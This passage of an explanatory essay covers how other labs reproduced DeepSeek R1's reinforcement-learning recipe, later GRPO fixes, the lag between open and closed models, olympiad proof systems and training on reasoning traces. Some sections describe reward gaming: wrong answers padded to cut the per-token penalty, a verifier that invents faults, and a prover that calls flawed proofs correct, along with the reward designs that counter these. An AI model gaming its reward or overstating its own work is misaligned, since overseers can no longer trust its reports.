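DeepSeek gives brief reasons for its disclosures. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it says it released the models "to support the research community" and expects others to use R1 to train better small models. In the *Nature* version, it adds that it wants to help the open-source community and the industry around it, and that smaller models can bring AI to people who can't afford the computing power for large ones. It says it shared its failures "to provide insights".

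These reasons fit the release of the weights, the licence and the negative results well, but they don't explain why DeepSeek withheld its data and training code, which would have helped researchers at least as much. It may have wanted to keep an advantage over other labs, or to avoid legal questions about where the material came from, but it gives neither reason.

DeepSeek also had less to lose by releasing the weights than OpenAI would have had. R1 is so large that few customers could run it themselves, and DeepSeek was selling access at a small fraction of o1's price. The release made the little-known company famous within days. This doesn't contradict DeepSeek's stated reasons, but it makes the release weak evidence of generosity.

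## What did competitors do with the R1 recipe?

Within a week of R1's release on 20 January 2025, outside researchers were posting their own versions of its reinforcement learning. They used models far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and most chose models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 series. They wanted to see whether rewarding correct answers would also produce long, self-correcting reasoning in smaller models.

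### The first replications

The quickest replication used Countdown, a game in which players combine a few given numbers to reach a target. From 3, 6, 7 and 25, for example, they can make 88 as 25 × 3 + 6 + 7. A program can check an answer instantly, so calculating the reward takes almost no compute. By 24 January, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had released *TinyZero*, code for training Qwen2.5 models on the game, with a sample command that uses two GPUs and a model with 3 billion parameters. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said on X that they had reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The reported cost was under $30.

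TinyZero was a $30 training run that taught a small model to play one number game. DeepSeek had spent about $202,000 on R1-Zero's reinforcement learning alone, yet The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* presented TinyZero as a replication of R1 itself. TinyZero was good evidence that the training signal works on a problem that is cheap to train on, but it didn't produce a rival to o1.

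A day after TinyZero, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, posted SimpleRL. They had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 problems from MATH and seen long reasoning and self-checking emerge. They said they had developed and run many of the experiments before R1 came out, so the R1 paper only partly explains how quickly they posted their results. By 30 January, Schmid (2025) had published *Mini-R1*, a step-by-step tutorial that beginners could follow to reproduce R1-Zero's "aha moment".

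Hugging Face had a more ambitious plan for Open-R1, which was to reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models first, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally the whole multi-stage training. On 26 May 2025, 126 days after R1's release, it announced that it had finished the first step. A year later, it still had not announced on the project's page that it had finished either of the other two. The released code can run GRPO, but that is far from producing a model that matches R1-Zero.

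Even checking DeepSeek's scores involved some guesswork. According to the R1 preprint, DeepSeek sampled between 4 and 64 answers per question, but the preprint doesn't give the number for each test, so Hugging Face had to choose its own. Hugging Face measured 63.0% on AIME for the largest distilled model, while DeepSeek reported 70.0%. The exam has only 30 problems, so results vary a lot between runs.

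### Falling short of DeepSeek's score

The R1 preprint reported that DeepSeek had also applied the kind of reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 47% on the 2024 AIME. Other groups could download the base Qwen model and try to match that score.

A team from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Tsinghua University tried the R1 recipe with plain GRPO and reached only 30%. *DAPO*, published on 17 March 2025, reports that other groups had run into similar trouble and suggests that the R1 paper may have left out critical details. The team then found several faults in its own run and corrected them one at a time. The table shows the score after each change, with earlier changes kept.

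| Change, in the order added | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning loses reward because it is long | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | The model stops trying unusual steps | 38% |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | A sudden penalty confuses the model | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | Long answers count too little per token | 42% |
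| Replace problems the model always or never solves | They teach the model nothing | 50% |

The order affects how much each change seems to contribute, so the last one may owe some of its eight points to the others.

The change to clipping addressed a problem called entropy collapse, in which the model's attempts at a problem become nearly identical, leaving GRPO little to compare. Clipping makes this worse because it limits how far a token's probability can usefully rise in proportion to its old value. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to only 1.2% in one round of attempts, while a token at 90% is effectively unrestricted. Even if the rare token rose by the maximum every time, it would need about 22 rounds to reach 50%. The team raised the upper limit to 28%, which cuts this to about 16 rounds. They left the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would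 let training push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

The last change was the most valuable. GRPO provides no training signal from a problem if all 16 attempts at it succeed. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all 16 attempts right in about 19% of cases, and at 99% this rises to 85%, so more of each batch is wasted as the model improves. The ByteDance team kept generating answers until each batch was filled with problems that had both correct and incorrect answers. This required generating more answers, but the team found that the model reached the same score sooner.

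The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The team also changed many of the training problems so that the answer was a whole number, because their checker sometimes misread fractions and roots. They released the resulting 17,000 problems and their code.

### A different route to the same score

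*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, matched DeepSeek's result without GRPO or most of these corrections. The researchers trained the same base model using PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and it scored 48.1% on AIME. They dropped DeepSeek's format reward, but the model still learned the format.

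Their main discovery was how to set up PPO for long reasoning. A setting called λ controls how far the training relies on predictions from PPO's value model instead of the real outcome. When λ is 1 and future rewards keep their full weight, the advantage at token $t$ reduces to

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

Here $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at token $t$. If λ is 0.95, the weight of the final outcome shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end. At 1,000 tokens back, the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so early reasoning steps are trained almost entirely on the value model's guesses. In their tests, training was unstable with λ at 0.95 and stable with λ at 1.

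Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their updates used 8,192 answers, while each of DeepSeek's used 512. Their 1,200 updates therefore took about 9.8 million answers, whereas ten times as many updates at DeepSeek's batch size would take about 6.1 million. The ByteDance team's claim to have needed half of DeepSeek's steps is a fairer comparison because the team also used 512 answers per update, although it generated others that it discarded.

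The main replications compare as follows.

| Project | Date | Starting model | Training effort disclosed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | By 24 January 2025 | Qwen2.5, up to 3 billion parameters in the sample command | Two GPUs; under $30 | Learned Countdown |
| SimpleRL | 25 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems | Long reasoning and self-checking |
| DAPO | 17 March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems; 16 attempts at each | 50% on AIME |
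| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems; 1,200 updates | 48.1% on AIME |
| Open-R1 | First step finished 26 May 2025 | Various | GRPO code for one or more eight-GPU machines | No completed copy of R1-Zero's training |

DeepSeek left out details that slowed other teams, probably including its unusually large clipping range. But Hu and colleagues succeeded with the ordinary 20% limit, so there can't have been one secret setting that everyone needed. The missing training data may have mattered more. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, training on the 7,500 problems in MATH soon stopped helping, while a larger and more varied collection kept improving the model.

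Either way, the delay was short. The ByteDance team published its better result 56 days after R1's release.

### How much came from Qwen?

All the groups in that table used Qwen models, which could have made the recipe look better than it was. In March 2025, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues) tested this by applying GRPO to ten base models from several developers, with about 8,000 problems for each. The scores below are averages over 32 attempts at AIME.

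| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 27.2% |

Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only the Qwen models improved meaningfully on AIME. The others improved on easier mathematics, with Llama's score on grade-school problems, for example, rising from 39.7% to 79.2%. Zeng and colleagues found that the larger Qwen base models checked their work and backtracked before any reinforcement learning, which they attributed to the synthetic text Alibaba had used in pretraining. This may also explain why DeepSeek got little from its own 7-billion-parameter model but 22.3% from Qwen2-Math-7B.

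Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence that the R1 recipe can create habits such as verifying and backtracking. The model hardly ever did either before training, but did so in about half its answers by the end of training. Zeng and colleagues also gave the base and trained models up to 128 attempts per problem, and the trained model still solved at least 13 percentage points more. If training had only made the model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce, this gap should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew.

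They also found limits that a team couldn't have learned from the preprint. Strict format rewards held weaker models back, because a model that can't yet follow the format loses reward for good reasoning. Training failed when the problems were too hard for the model. Fine-tuning first on ordinary worked solutions, a step somewhat like DeepSeek's cold start, left the model less able to explore later. DeepSeek's base model was strong enough to avoid some of these problems.

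Zeng and colleagues' results also show that a single run on a small test can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0% on AIME in one run but averaged 24.0%.

In February, Meyer had reported that a Hugging Face researcher expected DeepSeek's innovations to soon put reasoning agents on personal computers and phones. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough to achieve this. Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.5% on AIME, while DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained on R1's outputs, scored 28.9%.

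### Corrections to GRPO

Researchers led by Sea AI Lab in Singapore published another correction, called Dr. GRPO, in March 2025. Like the ByteDance team, they objected to GRPO's averaging over the length of each answer. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, each token in the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty. A model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. This may explain some of the growth in answer length that people had interpreted as deeper thought.

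Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one attempt in eight is right, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 2.65. If four are right, each correct attempt gets 1.0. Without the division, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5, so very hard and very easy problems no longer get extra weight.

In July, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced GSPO, which compares the old and new probabilities of whole answers rather than single tokens. This matters for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. After an update, the same token may take a different path, and its probability can jump for reasons that have little to do with learning. Averaging over the answer smooths out these jumps. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, but most replications used models that weren't, so they would not have had this problem.

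Researchers at Meta and several universities then studied how the gains grow with compute. Their October 2025 paper used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for experiments, compared with the 147,000 in DeepSeek's cost table for R1. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, which lets a lab predict the result of a large run from a smaller one. Some design choices raised the level at which the curve flattens, while many others only changed how quickly the model reached it. A lab could now plan its compute use from published figures, which OpenAI's charts for o1 had not allowed.

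### Companies that published their own recipes

The French company Mistral published a detailed paper with its first reasoning models, Magistral, in June 2025. It trained the larger one, Magistral Medium, by reinforcement learning without another reasoning model's traces, and reported 73.6% on the 2024 AIME. Its version of GRPO dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model, raised the upper clipping limit and removed groups of answers that gave no learning signal. *DAPO* had described all three changes less than three months earlier. Mistral released the smaller model's weights but withheld those of the larger one, which it sold.

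AI2 went further with OLMo 3 in November 2025, releasing the weights, the training data, the code and checkpoints from different stages of training. Its reinforcement learning combined GRPO with corrections from DAPO and Dr. GRPO, so AI2, a non-profit institute, benefited from what DeepSeek and its followers disclosed.

These releases show that R1's publication started a chain of borrowing in which labs named their sources, much as AlphaZero's had. Companies differed, however, on whether to publish their models' weights. The May 2026 model list from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5 as having open weights with no restrictions on use. Alibaba, whose open models had made many of the replications possible, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API.

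### What the closed labs gained

Closed labs could also read the R1 paper and use its recipe without telling anyone. There is little public evidence that they did. OpenAI's researchers cited R1 in their February 2025 paper on competitive programming, but the model they described, o3, existed before R1 came out.

Labs without a reasoning model had more to learn from R1. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced Grok 3 in February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, 35 days after R1. Raschka notes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that both companies added a button that switches on extended thinking, but he doesn't attribute this to R1. DeepSeek's final training runs had lasted less than twelve days in total, so a lab with everything ready could have tried the method within a month. More likely, both companies had been working on reasoning for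 some time and took at most confirmation or a few settings from R1.

A week after R1 appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called it an impressive model and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning it would bring them forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced the model in December and had already planned to launch it around that date, so the release is poor evidence that OpenAI changed its plans.

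OpenAI also cut prices. It charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, compared with $12 for o1-mini at its launch, and in June 2025 it cut the price of o3 by 80%. DeepSeek's price of $2.19 must have put pressure on OpenAI, since customers could compare the two. But OpenAI attributed the June cut to more efficient serving, and prices for a given level of performance had been falling before R1. Any pressure came mainly from the cheap product and the open weights, and customers would have responded in much the same way if DeepSeek had kept its recipe secret.

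The stock market's reaction is even weaker evidence of how other labs used the recipe. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors seem to have feared that AI would need fewer chips. The Independent wrote of a "trillion-dollar dent" in the US technology industry and repeated the claim that DeepSeek had built its model for under $6 million, which is roughly the cost of the base model alone.

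### Did R1 narrow the gap for long?

If R1's publication gave open-weight developers a lasting advantage, their models should have lagged less behind those of the closed labs afterwards. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. In October 2025, it estimated that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, also of Epoch, put the average for January to May 2026 at four months.

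This does not clearly show that the lag widened. The earlier estimate has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four, and Epoch had changed its method. For each day in 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They counted the open model as level if it won at least 5% of comparisons between resampled scores. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The rule matters for models like Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

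The figures also don't show a lasting gain for open models. Epoch rated Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, so the gap had already closed and reopened before R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports a similar pattern on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. It calls R1, which came four months after o1-preview, the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that R1 didn't fully catch up. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and Epoch's October list scored the new version at 139.6, about a point below the December 2024 version of o1. OpenAI had released o3, which scored 144.2, six weeks before the update.

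Other measurements give a similar range. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) finds that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a furniture assembly test. The true gap may be larger than Epoch's average, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

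Even perfect data on the lag between open and closed models couldn't isolate the effect of the R1 paper. The October average covers two years before R1 and nine months after it, so comparing it with the 2026 figure doesn't compare the periods before and after R1. Closed labs could also use the paper. For example, without it, a closed lab might have reached some level in March and an open lab in August. If the paper saved each of them two months, they would get there in January and June, and the lag Epoch measures would still be five months.

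Open developers also got better base models and more chips, and some may have trained on closed models' outputs. The series tracks only the best open model at any time, so a single company can move it, and it misses progress by universities and smaller firms. DeepSeek released R1's weights and recipe on the same day, which makes their effects harder to separate. The weights would have moved the open line even if DeepSeek had kept the recipe secret.

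## What do the mathematics systems of 2024 to 2026 show about disclosure?

Estimates of the lag between open and closed models depend heavily on the test. Olympiads make the comparison easier because everyone attempts the same new problems, which are released on a known date. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. Contestants have to prove their answers, so graders must read the whole argument.

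| System | Announced | Result | Who or what checked it | What the lab disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry (DeepMind) | January 2024 | 53% of IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years | Its own symbolic engine | Paper and code |
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (DeepMind) | 25 July 2024 | 28 of 42 points at the 2024 IMO | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Outline and proofs; AlphaProof paper on 12 November 2025 |
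| Experimental model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | 35 of 42 points on the 2025 problems | Three former IMO medallists | No recipe or model |
| Gemini Deep Think, internal version (DeepMind) | July 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO | An official result, according to DeepMind | No recipe |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (DeepSeek) | November 2025 | 83.3% on the 2025 problems, or 35 of 42 points | DeepSeek's own experts | Paper and weights |

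AlphaProof's grading is the best documented. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the graders were Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Myers, who chaired the committee that chose the problems. The system scored 28 points, one below the gold threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI ran its own test under contest rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or tools. The mathematician Terence Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method the developer had not disclosed before the contest.

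### How AlphaProof searched for proofs

A geometry proof often depends on adding a point or line that isn't in the original diagram. AlphaGeometry's language model proposes such additions, and its symbolic engine works out what follows from them. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 geometry problem in 19 seconds, after adding a single point that created several pairs of similar triangles. DeepMind had released the code of the first version, so readers could run and study that system.

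AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It treated proving as a game in which a position is an unfinished proof, with a list of statements still to be proved, and a move is a command such as "use induction". Lean rejects invalid moves and shows what remains to be proved after valid ones, so the search has exact rules, as in AlphaZero, and doesn't need a learned model like MuZero's.

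One command, unlike a chess move, can split a problem into several parts that all need proofs. In *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by Schrittwieser, Rigby (2025) writes that the search scores such a split by its hardest part. In a hypothetical example, if induction left an easy case rated 0.9 and a hard one rated 0.2, the search would value the induction at 0.2, because both cases must be proved.

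For training, DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from English into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and DeepMind trained it further on the proofs that Lean accepted. AlphaProof can still learn from a poorly translated problem by proving or disproving the altered statement. People translated the contest problems by hand, and a mistranslation there would have meant solving the wrong problem. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem and trained on those until it found a full solution, which took up to three days for some problems.

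A reader in July 2024 could have rebuilt the outline of this training loop but not the search. On announcement day, a member of a Lean forum asked whether each step of the search was a single command proposed by a language model. Wieser (2024) replied for the team in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* that this was probably among the technical details DeepMind had promised to release "soon", but he confirmed that the search took place in Lean, not English. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, in the newsletter Lemmata, later pieced together an explanation from DeepMind's post and a talk by Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, and noted how few primary sources there were.

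The general approach did not stay secret for long. Before DeepMind's paper came out, *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) described a DeepSeek program that also combined tree search with reinforcement learning on feedback from the Lean proof checker.

That paper, published in *Nature*, supplied much of the missing detail. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaProof trained on 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each of the original million problems if DeepMind started from the same set. A reader quoted another detail in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread where Wieser (2025) answered questions. Some olympiad problems require finding a value or a set of functions, and Lean can't check a proof until someone supplies the answer to be proved. For each of these problems, DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro propose hundreds of candidate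 answers. Anyone could copy this step because the model was public, though few could afford to train on 80 million statements.

### Why the AlphaProof paper took 475 days

DeepMind published the paper 475 days after announcing the result. In between, on 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the story to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers related to generative AI, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives the delay as up to six months and adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

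Berkowitz summarised DeepMind's response on his personal blog, which is a weak source for the company's position. According to him, DeepMind argued that researchers wasted less effort after the changes because they knew early which work they could publish, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year.

The embargo can't explain the whole delay. A six-month embargo starting at the announcement would have ended in late January 2025, 291 days before the paper appeared, though the embargo may have started later, once there was a manuscript. Douglas (2025), in *Talk on AlphaProof*, reported on 2 April that Hubert hoped to publish the paper before the July olympiad, so the team expected to publish and missed its target by about four months.

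Journal review could account for some of this time. *Nature* published MuZero 13 months after the preprint, but anyone could read the preprint in the meantime. AlphaProof's team did not post a preprint. On publication day, Wieser said there were no plans to post one, though he gave readers a free link to the article.

DeepMind released a preprint on AlphaGeometry 2, the other half of the 2024 system, in February 2025, a little over six months after the joint announcement (cited in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The timing fits the reported embargo, although one paper could easily fit by chance. The preprint also shows that DeepMind was willing to release a paper on its olympiad work before the AlphaProof paper came out. AlphaProof's long delay therefore came largely from a decision to wait for the journal. The publication review may have influenced that decision, but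 the evidence doesn't establish that it did.

By November 2025, rivals had less to gain from the AlphaProof paper. Deep Think had reached gold in July without Lean, and a forum member asked whether this meant AlphaProof's approach was lacking. Rivals also had less to gain from OpenAI's paper on o1-ioi by the time it came out.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs

Both 2025 gold-medal systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language rather than in Lean. That raises the problem of how to reward proofs during training, which had kept them out of R1's training. OpenAI credited its result to general advances in reinforcement learning and a lot of computation while the model was answering. The Decoder reports that the critic Gary Marcus asked about the model's architecture, training data and cost per problem, and that OpenAI withheld all three.

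DeepSeek published one solution four months later. Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. They collected 17,503 problems from a contest website, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The closer the verifier's score $s'$ was to the mathematician's score $s$, the higher its reward.

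This left a loophole. A verifier could correctly score a bad proof at 0 while inventing a fault that wasn't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The verifier's full reward is

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\times(1-|s'-s|)\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

An invented fault now lowers $R_{\text{meta}}$, and therefore the reward, even if the verifier's score is right. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

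DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. This model also had to grade its own work, because it had tended to call its proofs correct when the verifier could easily find faults. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\times(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z)$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ rewards an honest self-assessment, using the same two factors used to score the verifier. If the format is right and the self-assessment lists real faults, the rewards are as follows.

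| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model does best by finding and repairing its mistakes, and if it can't repair them, it gains by admitting them.

DeepSeek had avoided learned graders for R1's reasoning problems, but here it relied on one, which it kept retraining as the proofs improved. At first, people labelled the difficult new proofs. In the last two rounds, DeepSeek instead ran many independent checks on each proof and accepted a low score only if enough meta-verifications confirmed the fault. Shao and colleagues say the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement, but don't give a figure.

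Another lab could rebuild most of this. The paper includes the reward formulas and the grading prompts, and the training algorithm, GRPO, was already public. It doesn't give the number of proofs that mathematicians scored, the batch sizes, the learning rates or the compute. It also gives three thresholds in the automatic labelling rule as letters, without their values. But a team could download the weights and use DeepSeek's finished verifier.

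### How long open systems took to catch up

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six 2025 problems in November, about four months after OpenAI and DeepMind announced their gold medals. That gap is close to the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

The two performances were not equivalent. The 2025 problems and their solutions had been public for months, and Shao and colleagues don't say whether they filtered them out of the training data. DeepSeek also used a lot of computation. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then produced up to 512 revised proofs per round, for up to 16 rounds. If each revision also received 64 checks, one problem could require more than half a million checks. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation its model used, so the two can't be compared on that measure.

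DeepMind's Deep Think team had also published a test of 60 proof problems with grading guidelines, which DeepSeek used for a second comparison. According to grading by DeepSeek's own experts, DeepSeekMath-V2 did better than Deep Think on the easier half and was "competitive" on the harder half.

Shao and colleagues call Deep Think's gold medal an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs. DeepMind had not disclosed whether it trained a verifier like theirs, so this is partly a guess about the method. Still, it is a rare case of a follower saying what it learned from a result alone. They also cite a July 2025 paper by Huang and Yang, who claim in its title that the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro could win gold at the same olympiad. If they are right, outsiders needed almost no time to match the score with a closed model they could pay to use, and the four months DeepSeek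 took were the time needed to produce an open one.

AlphaProof is harder to compare, because later provers mostly reported results on newer contests. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent with solving, in Lean, all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. These scores suggest that others had passed AlphaProof's 2024 level within about a year and a half, although an open-source agent may run on a closed model.

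### Publishing the proofs and keeping the model

Labs can also publish mathematical work that outsiders can check without access to the system that produced it. OpenAI did this on a small scale in February 2026, when it posted an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions*. It acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results that also came from an unreleased model. OpenAI said finding those ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

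OpenAI made the largest release on 6 October 2026, publishing 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release included Lean versions of many proofs and abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

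An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted wanted AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind their results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the compute for individual problems. Engadget also writes that the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them.

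Outsiders can still check a great deal. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a program that turned a paper on irrational sums into 8,513 lines of verified Lean. An agent based on DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had solved the paper's main case, but the people who checked it did not need that agent. But checking requires the right version of the software. When a reader copied one of AlphaProof's proofs from the *Nature* supplement, Lean returned an error, probably because a command had changed since AlphaProof wrote the proof. The AlphaProof paper linked to the version needed.

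About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, which left 719. It also revised fourteen others to repair proofs or clarify conditions. Independent review of the rest will take much longer. Such early corrections show that publication was useful and that the remaining unformalized manuscripts should not yet count as theorems.

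A proof that passes Lean is not necessarily new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, and Lean would have accepted those proofs too.

A proof also can't show how the model found it. The number of attempts and any human help don't affect whether a theorem is true, but they matter for judging the model's abilities. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one agent answering one prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results. OpenAI acknowledged exceptions to its usual procedure, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up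 people had edited.

Rivals learn little about training from the manuscripts, but they learn what results to aim for. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model produced something OpenAI considered worth publishing on about 9% of the problems it tried. Competitors can also test their own systems on problems from published results. After DeepMind reported results on Erdős problems from a newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, the developers of the prover *h1* (2026) ran it on six of the same problem statements to compare success and cost. It solved five, and every attempt on the sixth hit Lean's time limit.

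## How much can one model learn from another's reasoning traces?

Full reasoning traces would have been more useful to a competitor than the abridged summaries OpenAI released with some of its manuscripts, because the competitor could have trained a model on the traces.

### How training on traces works

The developer needs a student model and a file of problems, each followed by the teacher's trace and answer. The student reads a problem and predicts the first token of the trace. Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely, then does the same for every later token. The loss for one example is

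$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the trace and answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives each token. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The student therefore learns most from tokens to which it gave low probability. Suppose the teacher makes an algebra mistake and then writes "Wait", where the student would most likely have written another line of working. After many such examples, the student becomes more likely to stop and check at similar points.

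The loss does not depend on whether the reasoning is right, so a developer who wants good reasoning has to remove bad traces before training, as DeepSeek did when it kept only correct and readable ones.

A trace gives the student much more to learn from than an answer does. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which carries at most about 10 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit per attempt. With a trace, the student has to predict every token, and R1's traces averaged about 6,130 tokens in a sample used in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026).

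The trace also divides a hard prediction into easy ones. A student trained only on "47 × 36 = 1,692" has to learn the whole multiplication at once. If the trace includes the steps 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 6 = 282 and 1,410 + 282 = 1,692, the student can learn each step separately and reuse it in other problems.

Students may learn very little from most tokens in a trace, though. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Bouyarmane (2026) trained students on one or two tokens per trace, about 0.05% of the total. In most cases, they matched or outperformed students trained on every token. But these students wrote their own traces and the teacher supplied corrections, a method called on-policy distillation, so the result may not hold for students that copy a teacher's text.

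Lu (2025) argues in *On-Policy Distillation* that feedback on every token makes this method much more compute-efficient. The method needs the teacher's probability for each token the student writes, which anyone with the teacher's weights can easily compute. A rival that can only read a closed model's output usually can't get these probabilities and has to train the student to imitate the output instead. R1's published weights therefore allowed a kind of distillation that R1's traces alone did not.

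### DeepSeek's six students

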